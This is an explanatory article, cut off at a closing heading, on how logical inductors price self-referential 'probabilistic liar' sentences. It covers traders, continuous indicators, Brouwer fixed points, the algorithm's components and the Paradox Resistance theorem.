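# How logical inductors assign prices to paradoxical self-referential sentences

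## What is a logical inductor, and how can a sentence be about its own price?

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities each day as it receives more theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the idea, treats the probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited money at those prices.

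Some of the sentences that a logical inductor prices are about its own prices. For example, a sentence of arithmetic can be true exactly when the inductor prices it below 80 cents on a particular day. This sentence is related to the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), and it seems at first to have no correct price, because a price below 80 cents makes it true and a price of 80 cents or more makes it false. Logical induction is one of several methods that logicians and formal epistemologists (philosophers who study belief with mathematical tools) have proposed for handling sentences about their own probability.

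### Uncertainty about logical facts

Nobody has the computing power to find the 10^100th digit of π. Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a blog post for mathematicians, that most of us would give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that this digit is a 7. But the digit isn't random, because the axioms of arithmetic already fix it. Someone could work it out by thinking for long enough, whereas finding out how a coin landed requires looking at it.

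Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, that claim follows from arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, they must be equally sure that it is not, by the same argument. They cannot assign a probability of 1/10 in either case. Garrabrant and colleagues, who make this argument about the 87,653rd digit, trace the problem back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Yuan generalizes it by noting that probabilities that obey all the usual laws amount to a distribution over the possible models of the axioms. A theorem holds in every model, so every theorem gets probability 1, however hard it is to prove.

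So the usual laws describe someone who has already finished all possible deductions, while the logical induction criterion is a standard for someone who is still working through them.

### Theorems, prices and traders

The definition starts with a **base theory** Γ, a consistent set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A deductive process supplies the theorems of Γ to the inductor gradually, in finite batches D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

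On day n the inductor gives every sentence φ a **price** P_n(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. A share of φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so P_n(φ) = 0.75 means that a share costs 75 cents and that the inductor gives φ a probability of 75%. One program must be able to compute the prices for every day.

Valuing shares before anyone knows which sentences are true requires **worlds**. A world is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". The worlds still possible on day n are those in which every theorem in D_n is true. Many of them contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. Until deduction reaches the 10^100th digit, that digit is a 7 in some worlds and an 8 in others. Early on, it is even both in some worlds, because "no digit is both 7 and 8" is a theorem that must appear in D_n before it rules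 those worlds out.

A **trader** is in effect a computer program that produces buy and sell orders for each day. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The size of each order must also depend continuously on the prices up to and including that day's, so that a tiny shift in a price can cause only a tiny shift in the order. This rules out "buy one share below 50 cents, otherwise sell one" but allows a strategy that slides gradually from buying to selling between 49 and 51 cents. The continuity requirement exists because of self-referential sentences.

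Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. The trade costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. In a world where φ is true and ψ false, the trader gains 3 dollars minus the 60 cents, or $2.40. In a world where φ is false and ψ true, the trader loses $2.60. The position on day n therefore has a value for each world not yet ruled out, rather than a single value.

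A trader **exploits** the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. More exactly, if T_i is the trade on day i, then the combined trades T_1 + … + T_n have a value in each world not yet ruled out on day n. The trader exploits the market when the set of these values, across all days n and all such worlds, is bounded below but not above.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share every day. Until 1+1=2 is proved on some day t, there are still possible worlds in which it is false, and in those worlds each purchase loses 50 cents. From day t on, each share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so each new purchase adds 50 cents of profit. The trader's worst possible loss is about t/2 dollars, and its profit grows without limit.

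A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars in total. Once "φ or ψ" is among the revealed theorems, at least one of the two is true in every world consistent with those theorems, so the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering those prices, even though none of these shares ever pays out.

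A market meets the **logical induction criterion**, and is called a logical inductor over Γ, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market for any Γ whose axioms a program can list.

The criterion loosens an older standard. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with Dutch book arguments. They argued that someone whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker can arrange such bets by knowing just one theorem that the other party does not. The new criterion allows the inductor to lose such bets, but not to lose without limit to an opponent with bounded risk and modest computing power.

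### What the criterion guarantees

The criterion constrains prices only in the long run. Exploitation requires unlimited gains, so a finite number of bad prices doesn't violate the criterion. If somebody overwrote the first million days of an inductor's prices with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor.

The useful guarantees are about infinite sequences of sentences. A sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is efficiently computable if a program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n, with no limit on how long it takes to find out whether that sentence is true. For such a sequence, a typical guarantee describes how P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, behaves as n grows. For example, if every φ_n is a theorem, these prices approach 1.

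A logical inductor can give provable sentences high prices long before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, there is a sentence stating that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program proves each sentence, but the run for input n may finish long after day n. Even so, for large n, the inductor's price for the nth sentence is close to 1 by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these sentences at low prices and profit when the runs finish. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to 0.1.

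None of this fixes the price of one sentence on one day. The price of each sentence eventually settles, and it settles at 1 if the sentence is a theorem, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that no general method can say when. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Then one could test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a day after the named day on which the price is still outside the margin. One search would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem settles below 1. But no program can decide in general what is provable in arithmetic, so no program can name these days.

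The algorithm's inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by brute-force search through possible price lists, and they did not work out its running time. What follows therefore describes what a standard of rational pricing implies, not how any working system behaves.

### How arithmetic can describe the inductor

Sentences of Peano arithmetic are about whole numbers, but they can also be about prices, through a method Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. A fixed mechanical scheme gives every sentence a code number. Proofs are strings of symbols too, so they also have code numbers. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that there is then an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when some number encodes a valid proof of φ. The same method works for the step-by-step record of a computer program's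 run.

For this to be useful, Γ must have a formula for every computable function f that, for each input n, provably picks out the number f(n) and no other. Peano arithmetic meets this requirement. A logical inductor is itself a computable function that takes the day n and the code number of φ and returns the rational number P_n(φ). So "P_n(φ) < 0.8" is shorthand for an ordinary, though very long, sentence of arithmetic.

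Such sentences are quick to write down because they contain the inductor's program, not the result of running it. Writing "P_n(φ) < 0.8" only requires copying out the program and filling in two inputs, even though computing P_n(φ) might take longer than the age of the universe. Such sentences are also always decidable, because the computation ends with a definite number, and the record of the run can serve as a proof that this number is below 0.8 or that it isn't.

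In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) contrast this with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, which usually adds a special operator for "the agent believes that". A logical inductor needs no such operator because sentences about its prices are already sentences of arithmetic, so banning them would mean banning part of arithmetic.

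### A sentence about itself

So far φ and "P_n(φ) < 0.8" are two different sentences. To make a sentence about its own price one needs the **diagonal lemma**, the tool behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It applies to any property F of numbers that the language can express. For each such F there is a sentence δ for which Γ proves

δ ↔ F(code of δ).

In words, δ is provably equivalent to the claim that δ's own code number has the property F. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, gives a proof that is a few lines long. It uses a function sub(x, y), which takes the formula with code number x, replaces its variable with the number y, and returns the code number of the result. Arithmetic can describe this function because it only manipulates symbols.

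1. Form the formula F(sub(v, v)), in which v is a variable, and let a be its code number.
2. Put a in place of v. The result is the sentence F(sub(a, a)). Call it δ.
3. Work out the number sub(a, a). By definition it is the code number of what one gets by putting a into the formula with code number a. But that is exactly what step 2 did, and the outcome was δ.
4. So sub(a, a) is the code number of δ, and δ, which attributes F to sub(a, a), attributes F to its own code number.

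δ contains instructions for constructing a sentence, and the sentence they produce is δ itself. This avoids an infinite regress because δ does not have to contain a copy of itself.

The **probabilistic liar** now takes one more step. Fix a threshold p, say 0.8, and a day n. Let F be the property "is the code number of a sentence whose price on day n is below 0.8". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence, χ_n, for which Γ proves

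χ_n ↔ (P_n(χ_n) < 0.8).

Repeating this construction for each day gives an efficiently computable sequence χ_1, χ_2, χ_3, …, since only the day number changes from one sentence to the next. Each χ_n is about its price on day n only, so the price of χ_100 on day 99 or day 101 doesn't affect whether χ_100 is true.

The inductor comes first, as a finite program that prices every sentence of the language. One can then build χ_n with that program written into it, and there is no circularity because χ_n is one of the sentences the program already prices. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, each day's list gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences, and all others have price 0 by default. If χ_5 is not on the list on day 5, its price is 0, which is below 0.8, so χ_5 is true.

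### No price agrees with the truth

Here is what happens to χ_n at various prices on day n, and to someone who buys a share at that price.

| Price on day n | Is χ_n true? | A share pays | Buyer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.50 | yes | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0.79 | yes | 1.00 | +0.21 |
| 0.80 | no | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.90 | no | 0 | −0.90 |
| 1 | no | 0 | −1.00 |

At 50 cents the sentence is true and the share was too cheap. At 90 cents it is false and the share was too dear. Certainty fares worst: a price of 1 makes the sentence false, and a price of 0 makes it true. Prices just under 80 cents come closest, and even they miss the truth value by 20 cents. Anyone who can see the day's price to enough decimal places knows at once whether χ_n is true, and so knows that the price is wrong and in which direction. (As the days go by, an inductor's prices for these sentences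 converge to 0.8, right at the edge of the jump.)

The probabilistic liar does not lead to a contradiction, unlike the ordinary liar, a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not true". The ordinary contradiction follows from the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it states, which Alfred Tarski took to be part of what "true" means. Applied to λ, this principle implies that λ is true if and only if it is not. No comparable principle ties prices to truth. A price is a number that a program outputs, and it can be wrong. If the price on day n is below 0.8, χ_n is true, and otherwise it is false. Neither case is paradoxical, but no price can match the truth value of χ_n.

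Campbell-Moore makes the same comparison for a sentence with threshold 1/2. Her probabilistic liar causes no contradiction under the basic assumptions that make λ contradictory, but it conflicts with other principles that seem harmless, such as the requirement that a rational person be certain of exactly what her own probabilities are.

Sentences like this can also arise in everyday situations. Campbell-Moore gives an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is too bad at acting to fake this. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. For example, she won't be promoted if she is 90% confident, but she will be if she is 10% confident. Once she understands the arrangement, she can't settle on any degree of confidence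 and still regard it as matching the facts.

Alice has a way out that is not available for χ_n, because she may not know what her boss is like. She can then be 70% confident and wrong without anything odd having happened. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in her position should never believe the rule that links her promotion to her confidence, because she would then be regarding herself as an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on the matter reliably point away from the truth. Campbell-Moore replies that this cannot work for the arithmetical version, where the link between the sentence and its probability is a theorem that anyone who is certain of the axioms and follows the proof has to accept. An inductor over Γ is in the same position, because for each n, the equivalence between χ_n and "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" follows from theorems that the deductive process will eventually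 produce.

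## Why is there a stable price for a sentence that undermines its own price?

No price for the probabilistic liar matches its truth value, but the inductor still has to list one. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct uses the traders' orders to find prices at which the traders, taken together, have almost nothing to gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The traders' orders on day n depend on that day's prices, and the inductor sets those prices based on the orders. To avoid this circularity, each trader submits a formula that gives the number of shares it would buy or sell at any prices the inductor might choose. The inductor uses all the formulas to set the prices, and the formulas then give the orders at those prices. The inductor also acts as market maker, which means that it takes the other side of the traders' net order. If they buy 0.3 shares more than they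 sell, the inductor sells them 0.3 shares.

### Orders that jump

With a threshold of 0.5, the liar sentence χ_n is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At 49 cents it buys, χ_n is true, and it gains 51 cents. At 50 cents it sells, χ_n is false, and it keeps the 50 cents. It gains at least 50 cents at every price. Its order jumps from buying one share to selling one share without passing through zero, so it trades at every price. If the market maker raised the price whenever the trader bought and lowered it whenever the trader sold, the price would cross 50 cents back and forth forever.

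Such a trader could trade one liar sentence, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then repeat this with a later one. It would gain at least 50 cents each time and never have more than 50 cents at risk. It would therefore exploit every possible market, so if the definition allowed such traders, there would be no logical inductors.

### Orders that slide

The continuity requirement rules this trader out. As a substitute for a yes-or-no test such as "the price is above 50 cents", Garrabrant and colleagues use a **continuous indicator**. For numbers x and y and a small margin δ, it has these values:

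- Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y
- Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ
- Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x > y + δ

With y = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the indicator is 0 at 50 cents, 0.3 at 53 cents, and 1 at 60 cents and above. It is 0 whenever x fails the test and only slightly positive when x barely passes. Ind_δ(x < y) is the mirror image and rises as x falls below y.

Traders can build this indicator from the operations allowed in their formulas: looking up prices, rational constants, addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can never divide by zero. All of these are continuous, so every formula made from them is continuous too, and none can be a test that jumps from 0 to 1.

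Here is a sliding version of the trader above. If x is the price of χ_n, it orders

Ind_0.1(x < 0.5) − Ind_0.1(x > 0.5)

shares, where a negative number means selling. It buys a full share at 40 cents or less, half a share at 45 cents and nothing at 50 cents. Above that it sells, half a share at 55 cents and a full share from 60 cents up. If it is the only trader, the price is 50 cents and nobody trades.

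Now add a second trader who places the same order whatever the price. The price has to move until the two orders cancel.

| Second trader's order | Total order for prices from 0.40 to 0.60 | Price at which the total is 0 | Is χ_n true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5 − x)/0.1 | 0.50 | no |
| buy 0.3 shares | (0.5 − x)/0.1 + 0.3 | 0.53 | no |
| sell 0.2 shares | (0.5 − x)/0.1 − 0.2 | 0.48 | yes |

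At 53 cents, the sliding trader sells the 0.3 shares that the other trader buys. χ_n is then false, so the shares pay nothing and the buyer loses 15.9 cents to the sliding trader. At 48 cents, the sliding trader buys 0.2 shares. χ_n is then true, so the sliding trader gains 10.4 cents from the seller.

More generally, if the second trader orders c shares, with c between −1 and 1, the price is p + cδ. Finding this price only requires solving an equation about the orders. The truth value of χ_n still jumps at 50 cents, but it does not appear in the equation, so we can find the price without first working out whether χ_n is true or on which side of 50 cents the price will fall. We learn both afterward by comparing the price with 50 cents.

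If the second trader wants to buy two shares at any price, the orders can't cancel, because the sliding trader never sells more than one. The price then rises to $1 and stays there, and the inductor sells the other share. The inductor can't lose money on this sale, because no share ever pays more than $1.

### Stable prices for many sentences at once

With a single sentence, one can find the stable price by drawing a graph. But a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. For example, a trader might buy φ only when φ is cheaper than ψ. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, call the traders' formulas "joint" demand schedules for this reason. The algorithm cannot settle the prices one after another, because changing one price can change the orders for every other sentence.

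Let T be any trading formula for day n, and take the prices of all earlier days as given. The **Fixed Point Lemma** guarantees that there is a list of prices V for day n at which T's trade has a value of at most 0 in every world.

The proof uses a mapping that takes one list of prices and returns another. Write T(V)[φ] for the number of shares of φ that T orders at prices V. The new price of φ is

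fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

So the mapping raises the price of each sentence T buys, lowers the price of each sentence T sells, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is odd, but the mapping only has to work for the proof.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem applies to continuous mappings from a solid cube, of any finite number of dimensions, into itself. It states that every such mapping leaves at least one point where it is. The price mapping meets the conditions:

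1. T trades only finitely many sentences, say k of them. A list of k prices between 0 and 1 is a point in a k-dimensional cube.
2. Because of the cut-off, the new prices also lie between 0 and 1, so the mapping never leaves the cube.
3. T's orders depend continuously on the prices, and so do the results of adding them to the prices and cutting off at 0 and 1.

There is therefore a list of prices that the mapping returns unchanged. For a single sentence, the mapping can be drawn as a graph in a square, with the old price on the horizontal axis and the new price on the vertical axis. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the two prices are equal. The jumping trader's mapping is discontinuous: it sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, so its graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

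T cannot gain anything at the fixed point. If T buys a sentence φ, the mapping raises φ's price unless it is already $1. The mapping leaves prices unchanged at the fixed point, so the price must be $1, and T pays $1 for a share that pays at most $1. If T sells φ, the price must be $0 by the same reasoning, so T receives nothing for a share on which it may owe $1. If T does neither, φ adds nothing to the value of the trade. The trade's total value across all sentences is therefore at most $0.

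This holds both in worlds where χ_n is true and in worlds where it is false, so the proof doesn't depend on what χ_n means, and a liar sentence is no harder to price this way than "1+1=2".

### How the algorithm finds the prices

Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but gives no way of finding it. Applying the mapping over and over does not always find one. For the sliding trader on its own, starting from 52 cents, the mapping gives 32 cents and then alternates between $1 and $0 forever.

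The exact fixed point may also be irrational, but the inductor can list only rational prices. For example, a trader may multiply a price by itself, so it can order 1/2 − x² shares of a sentence that costs x. That order is zero only when x is the square root of 1/2, which is irrational.

The part of the algorithm called **MarketMaker** therefore uses approximate prices. It tries all possible lists of rational prices one by one and stops at the first list for which the day's trade gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth values of the k traded sentences matter, and these have at most 2^k combinations. The search always ends. The largest possible gain is at most 0 at the fixed point and changes continuously with the prices, so it stays below 2^−n throughout some small region around that point, and every such region contains rational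 prices.

The allowance halves every day, so the trader that MarketMaker faces can gain at most $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1 in total. The trader therefore can't exploit the market.

Because of this allowance, more than one price may pass the test, and the liar sentence can be true at one passing price and false at another. Suppose the sliding trader is the only trader on day 10, when the allowance is about 0.1 cents. A price of 50 cents passes because nobody trades, and it makes χ_10 false. A price of 49.99 cents also passes, because the trader buys a thousandth of a share and gains at most 0.05 cents, but it makes χ_10 true. Whether χ_10 is true therefore depends on which of these two prices comes first in MarketMaker's list, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify the order.

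### Combining all traders into one

MarketMaker can protect the inductor against any one trader, but the criterion requires protection against all of the infinitely many polynomial-time traders. Adding up their orders would not be enough, because one trader's losses could cancel out another's gains, and MarketMaker would then accept prices that the second trader could exploit.

A part of the algorithm called **Budgeter** prevents this by capping a trader's losses at b dollars. Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader's earlier trades have lost $4 in some world not yet ruled out. If today's order could lose another $2 in that world, Budgeter cuts the whole order in half. If the trader's orders, before any shrinking, would have used up the budget on an earlier day in some world that was possible then, Budgeter permanently stops it from trading. The factor by which Budgeter shrinks an order is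 continuous in the day's prices, so the fixed-point argument still applies. Budgeter does not change the orders of a trader whose possible losses always stay below b.

The third part, **TradingFirm**, combines these budgeted traders. It goes through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial time limit, and runs each program only up to its limit. If the program produces a valid formula in time, TradingFirm uses it; otherwise it treats the order as zero. This covers every polynomial-time trader without determining which programs run in polynomial time. TradingFirm adds the kth trader on day k, with one copy for each whole-dollar budget b, and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^−(k+b).

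With these weights, the budgeted traders can lose at most $2 in total. If some trader could exploit the market, so could a version of it with a large enough budget. TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains, minus at most $2, so it would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that TradingFirm can never gain more than $1 in total. So no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

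This still allows an individual trader to make large profits. The same figures imply only that the kth trader with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is $98,304 for the tenth trader with a $5 budget.

For χ_n, the combined order contains sliding traders with many different margins, as well as traders who buy or sell for unrelated or foolish reasons. The total is still continuous, so there is a stable price. The trader in the example who always buys 0.3 shares can keep the price at 53 cents only while its budget lasts.

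### What continuity achieves and what it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the inductor's success with paradoxical sentences to the continuity requirement. They argue that something like it is "strictly necessary" for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself, because the jumping trader leaves no equilibrium price. They also suspect, but do not prove, that reasoners with limited powers of deduction can use continuity as a general method for avoiding the classic paradoxes.

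The jumping trader shows that some restriction is necessary, but it need not take this form. Garrabrant and colleagues mention alternatives, such as letting a trader's formula give a set of acceptable orders at each price instead of a single order. *Market Logic I*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a market this way using Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to mappings whose values are sets. A trader may then buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price above, with no margin in between. But at exactly 50 cents, it must accept any order from buying one share to selling one.

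This removes the margin, but the trader can now lose money. If it replaces the sliding trader in the earlier example, where a second trader always sells 0.2 shares, the only stable price is exactly 50 cents, and the orders cancel only if the first trader buys those 0.2 shares. Since χ_n is false at 50 cents, the first trader loses 10 cents on the purchase, whereas the sliding trader made 10.4 cents against the same seller. The first trader can respond to any difference from 50 cents, however small, but it can't control its order at exactly 50 cents, where the price settles.

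The drawback of continuous formulas is that no trader can act fully on arbitrarily small price differences. At a price of 49.9 cents, for example, a full share of χ_n would earn 50.1 cents, but the sliding trader buys only a hundredth of a share and earns about half a cent.

A trader can choose a narrower margin, but it has to do so before the price is set, and the price then depends on that choice. If the sliding trader reduces δ from 0.1 to 0.001 while the other trader still buys 0.3 shares, the price is 50.03 cents instead of 53. The sliding trader sells 0.3 shares in both cases, because the price is set where the orders cancel. The narrower margin only brings the price closer to the threshold, and the prices of successive liar sentences converge to that same threshold.

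## Why do the prices of probabilistic liars converge to the threshold?

A trader who sees that a liar sentence's price is far from its threshold knows whether to buy or sell, and so can easily profit. An inductor can set any finite number of such prices, but not infinitely many. From this, Garrabrant and colleagues derive the **Paradox Resistance** theorem, which states that the prices converge to the threshold.

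### What the theorem states

The theorem applies to every logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ that can describe computations. Fix a rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, and take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences χ_1, χ_2, χ_3, … such that, for every n, Γ proves

χ_n ↔ (P_n(χ_n) < p).

Then P_n(χ_n) converges to p as n grows.

The threshold is rational so that the sentence can state it exactly, as a fraction. It must be above 0 because no price is below 0, so "my price is below 0" would be false rather than paradoxical. The sequence must be efficiently computable so that traders can write down χ_n in time to trade it on day n. Γ must prove each equivalence. Otherwise, χ_n could have a low price and still be false in some world that is never ruled out, and a trader who bought it could not count on the payout.

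The prices in this limit are for a different sentence each day: χ_1 on day 1, χ_2 on day 2, and so on. The price of any single liar sentence converges to a value other than the threshold.

### Portfolios with a known value

The proof uses a more general result, **Affine Provability Induction**. It is about portfolios that combine some cash with some shares, where either amount can be negative. ("Affine" is the mathematical term for a constant plus multiples of other quantities.) Suppose there is one portfolio A_n for each day, and that these portfolios meet three conditions:

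1. A program can write down the formula for A_n in time polynomial in n.
2. The amounts of cash and shares may depend on the prices up to and including day n, but only continuously.
3. The amounts in A_n, added up without their signs, never exceed some fixed bound.

If every A_n is worth at least b dollars in every world consistent with Γ, then the price of A_n on day n is at least b in the limit. That is, for any margin ε, the price stays above b − ε from some day on. The same holds for "at most b" and "exactly b".

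The slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so one share in each possible output for input n is together worth exactly $1. The three prices on day n must therefore add up to nearly $1 for large n, even if nobody can yet tell which output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe groups of seven sentences of which exactly three are true. The inductor learns to keep the sum of the seven prices at about $3 while the individual prices rise and fall.

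Suppose each day's portfolio is worth at least $1 in every consistent world, but on infinitely many days it costs 95 cents or less. A trader can buy the portfolio on one of those days and wait. The deductive process eventually rules out every world in which that portfolio is worth less than $1, which leaves the trader at least 5 cents ahead in every remaining world. By repeating this with later portfolios, the trader can make unlimited gains.

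A real trader must limit its debts as well as make its orders continuous. Purchases may take longer and longer to settle, so a trader who bought whenever the price was low could accumulate more and more unsettled purchases, and there might always be a world not yet ruled out in which most of them had lost money. The traders in the proofs therefore keep track of their unsettled purchases and scale down new ones to keep the total within a fixed limit. Checking whether a purchase is settled can itself be slow, so one of these traders spends only a limited number of steps on the check each day and treats a purchase as unsettled until a check succeeds. It misses many bargains this way, but there are infinitely many, so another always comes along once its old purchases are settled.

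### The proof

Suppose p = 0.8 and the price of χ_n is 75 cents or less on infinitely many days n. For each of those days, Γ proves χ_n, because the record of the price calculation proves that the price is below 80 cents, which implies χ_n. Infinitely many theorems therefore cost at most 75 cents. If instead the price is 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, Γ refutes χ_n for each of them, so infinitely many refutable sentences cost at least 85 cents.

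The prices of an efficiently computable sequence of theorems have to approach 1, but the liar sentences from the days when the price is below the threshold may not form such a sequence. Picking them out requires computing the inductor's prices, which can take far longer than polynomial time. Affine Provability Induction avoids this problem because the amounts in a portfolio may depend on the day's prices. The portfolio can therefore be empty on all the other days without a list of those days in advance.

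For the first half of the proof, the portfolio is

Ind_{1/n}(P_n(χ_n) < p) × (1 − χ_n).

This is $1 in cash minus one share of χ_n, multiplied by the continuous indicator with margin 1/n. It is worth exactly 0 in every world consistent with Γ. If the price is p or more, the indicator is 0 and the portfolio is empty. If the price is below p, then χ_n is a theorem, so the share is worth $1 and cancels the cash. By Affine Provability Induction, the price of the portfolio must tend to 0 as well:

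Ind_{1/n}(P_n(χ_n) < p) × (1 − P_n(χ_n)) → 0.

The second half uses one share of χ_n, multiplied by the indicator for prices above p. This portfolio is also worth 0 in every consistent world, because whenever it contains any of the share, χ_n is false. Therefore

Ind_{1/n}(P_n(χ_n) > p) × P_n(χ_n) → 0.

With p = 0.8, both indicators reach 1 at a distance of 5 cents from the threshold from day 20 on, because 1/20 = 0.05. From then on the two products have these values:

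| Price on day n | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 |

If the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, the first product would be at least 0.25 on those days and could not tend to 0. If the price were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, the second product would be at least 0.85 on those days and could not tend to 0 either. Since both products tend to 0, the price stays between 75 and 85 cents from some day on. The same argument works for any other margin in place of 5 cents, so the prices converge to 80 cents.

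### How close the prices come, and how soon

The two products also imply that the gap between the price and 80 cents shrinks faster than 1/n. When the price is below 80 cents, the factor 1 − P_n(χ_n) is more than 0.2, so the first product can approach zero only if the indicator does. Close to the threshold, the indicator equals n times the gap, so n times the gap must approach zero. The second product gives the same result for prices above 80 cents.

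The proof would also work with a margin of 2^−n, which a trader can write down quickly. So from some day on, the price on day n is less than 2^−n dollars from the threshold. More generally, the gap eventually falls below any sequence of positive margins that a program can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the prices as so close to 80% that traders can't tell which side they are on, and this result makes that description precise.

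The theorem guarantees nothing about the price on any particular day. For every margin there is a day after which the prices stay within that margin of the threshold, but that day can be arbitrarily late, and the proof gives no way to calculate it. No single day could work for all inductors, because an inductor whose prices on any one day are replaced with zeros is still a logical inductor. The liar sentence for that day, written with the altered program, then has a price of 0 and is true.

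The known result about uncomputable rates of convergence rules out a general method that works for every theorem. The liar sentences are one special sequence, so the result doesn't settle whether a program could compute the rate of convergence for one particular inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the general relation between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

Nor does the theorem say on which side of the threshold a price will fall, so it leaves open whether χ_n is true.

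### The life of one liar sentence

Before day n, a share of χ_n is a bet that its price on day n will be below 80 cents. The share pays a dollar if that happens, so it is worth more the lower traders expect that price to be.

Long before day n, the price of χ_n may be unrelated to the 80-cent threshold. In the algorithm, it is 0 until some trader includes χ_n in its orders. But for large n, the price must be close to 80 cents well before day n. Suppose χ_2m costs only 70 cents on day m, for infinitely many m. A trader could buy it on day m and sell it on day 2m, when its price is close to 80 cents by Paradox Resistance. The trader would earn about 10 cents a share without waiting to find out whether the sentence is true. If the early price were 90 cents, the trader could sell first and buy back later. The halfway price must therefore converge to 80 cents, and so must the price at longer lead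 times, such as the price of χ_m² (the liar sentence for day m²) on day m.

On day n, the inductor publishes a price extremely close to 80 cents, which fixes the truth value of χ_n for good. In principle, anyone can now see which side of 80 cents the price is on, but traders can't do this immediately. On day n+1, their formulas can refer to the day-n price only through continuous functions, and a gap that was too small for them to act on the day before will usually still be too small. A trader could instead run the inductor's program to get the exact price, but a polynomial-time trader doesn't have enough time to do that yet.

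A trader will have time to compute day n's prices later, because the time available to it grows with the day number. Suppose, for illustration, that this computation takes 2^n steps, which is about a billion for day 30. By about day one billion, a trader can run the whole computation in time proportional to the day number, and then buy χ_30 if it is true or sell it if it is false. For large n, such trades move the price of χ_n close to 1 or 0 by the time traders can run the computation.

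The deductive process may take even longer. If on day m it outputs the theorems with proofs of at most m characters, then a proof that writes out a billion steps of computation will not appear until after day one billion. The price of χ_n still tends to 1 if χ_n is true and to 0 if χ_n is false, as it does for every sentence that Γ can prove or disprove.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing an inductor's prices as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. If the rows are the liar sentences in order, the prices along the diagonal approach 0.8, while the prices in each row approach either 0 or 1.

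A theorem called **Preemptive Learning** connects the rows and the diagonal. It implies that if every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence reaches a price of at least q at some point on or after its own day, then the prices on the diagonal are at least q in the limit. Suppose all the liar sentences from some point on were true. Each one's price would eventually rise to nearly 1, so the diagonal would approach 1 instead of 0.8. The same argument in reverse shows that they can't all be false from some point on. So infinitely many liar sentences are true and infinitely many are false.

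### How often the sentences are true

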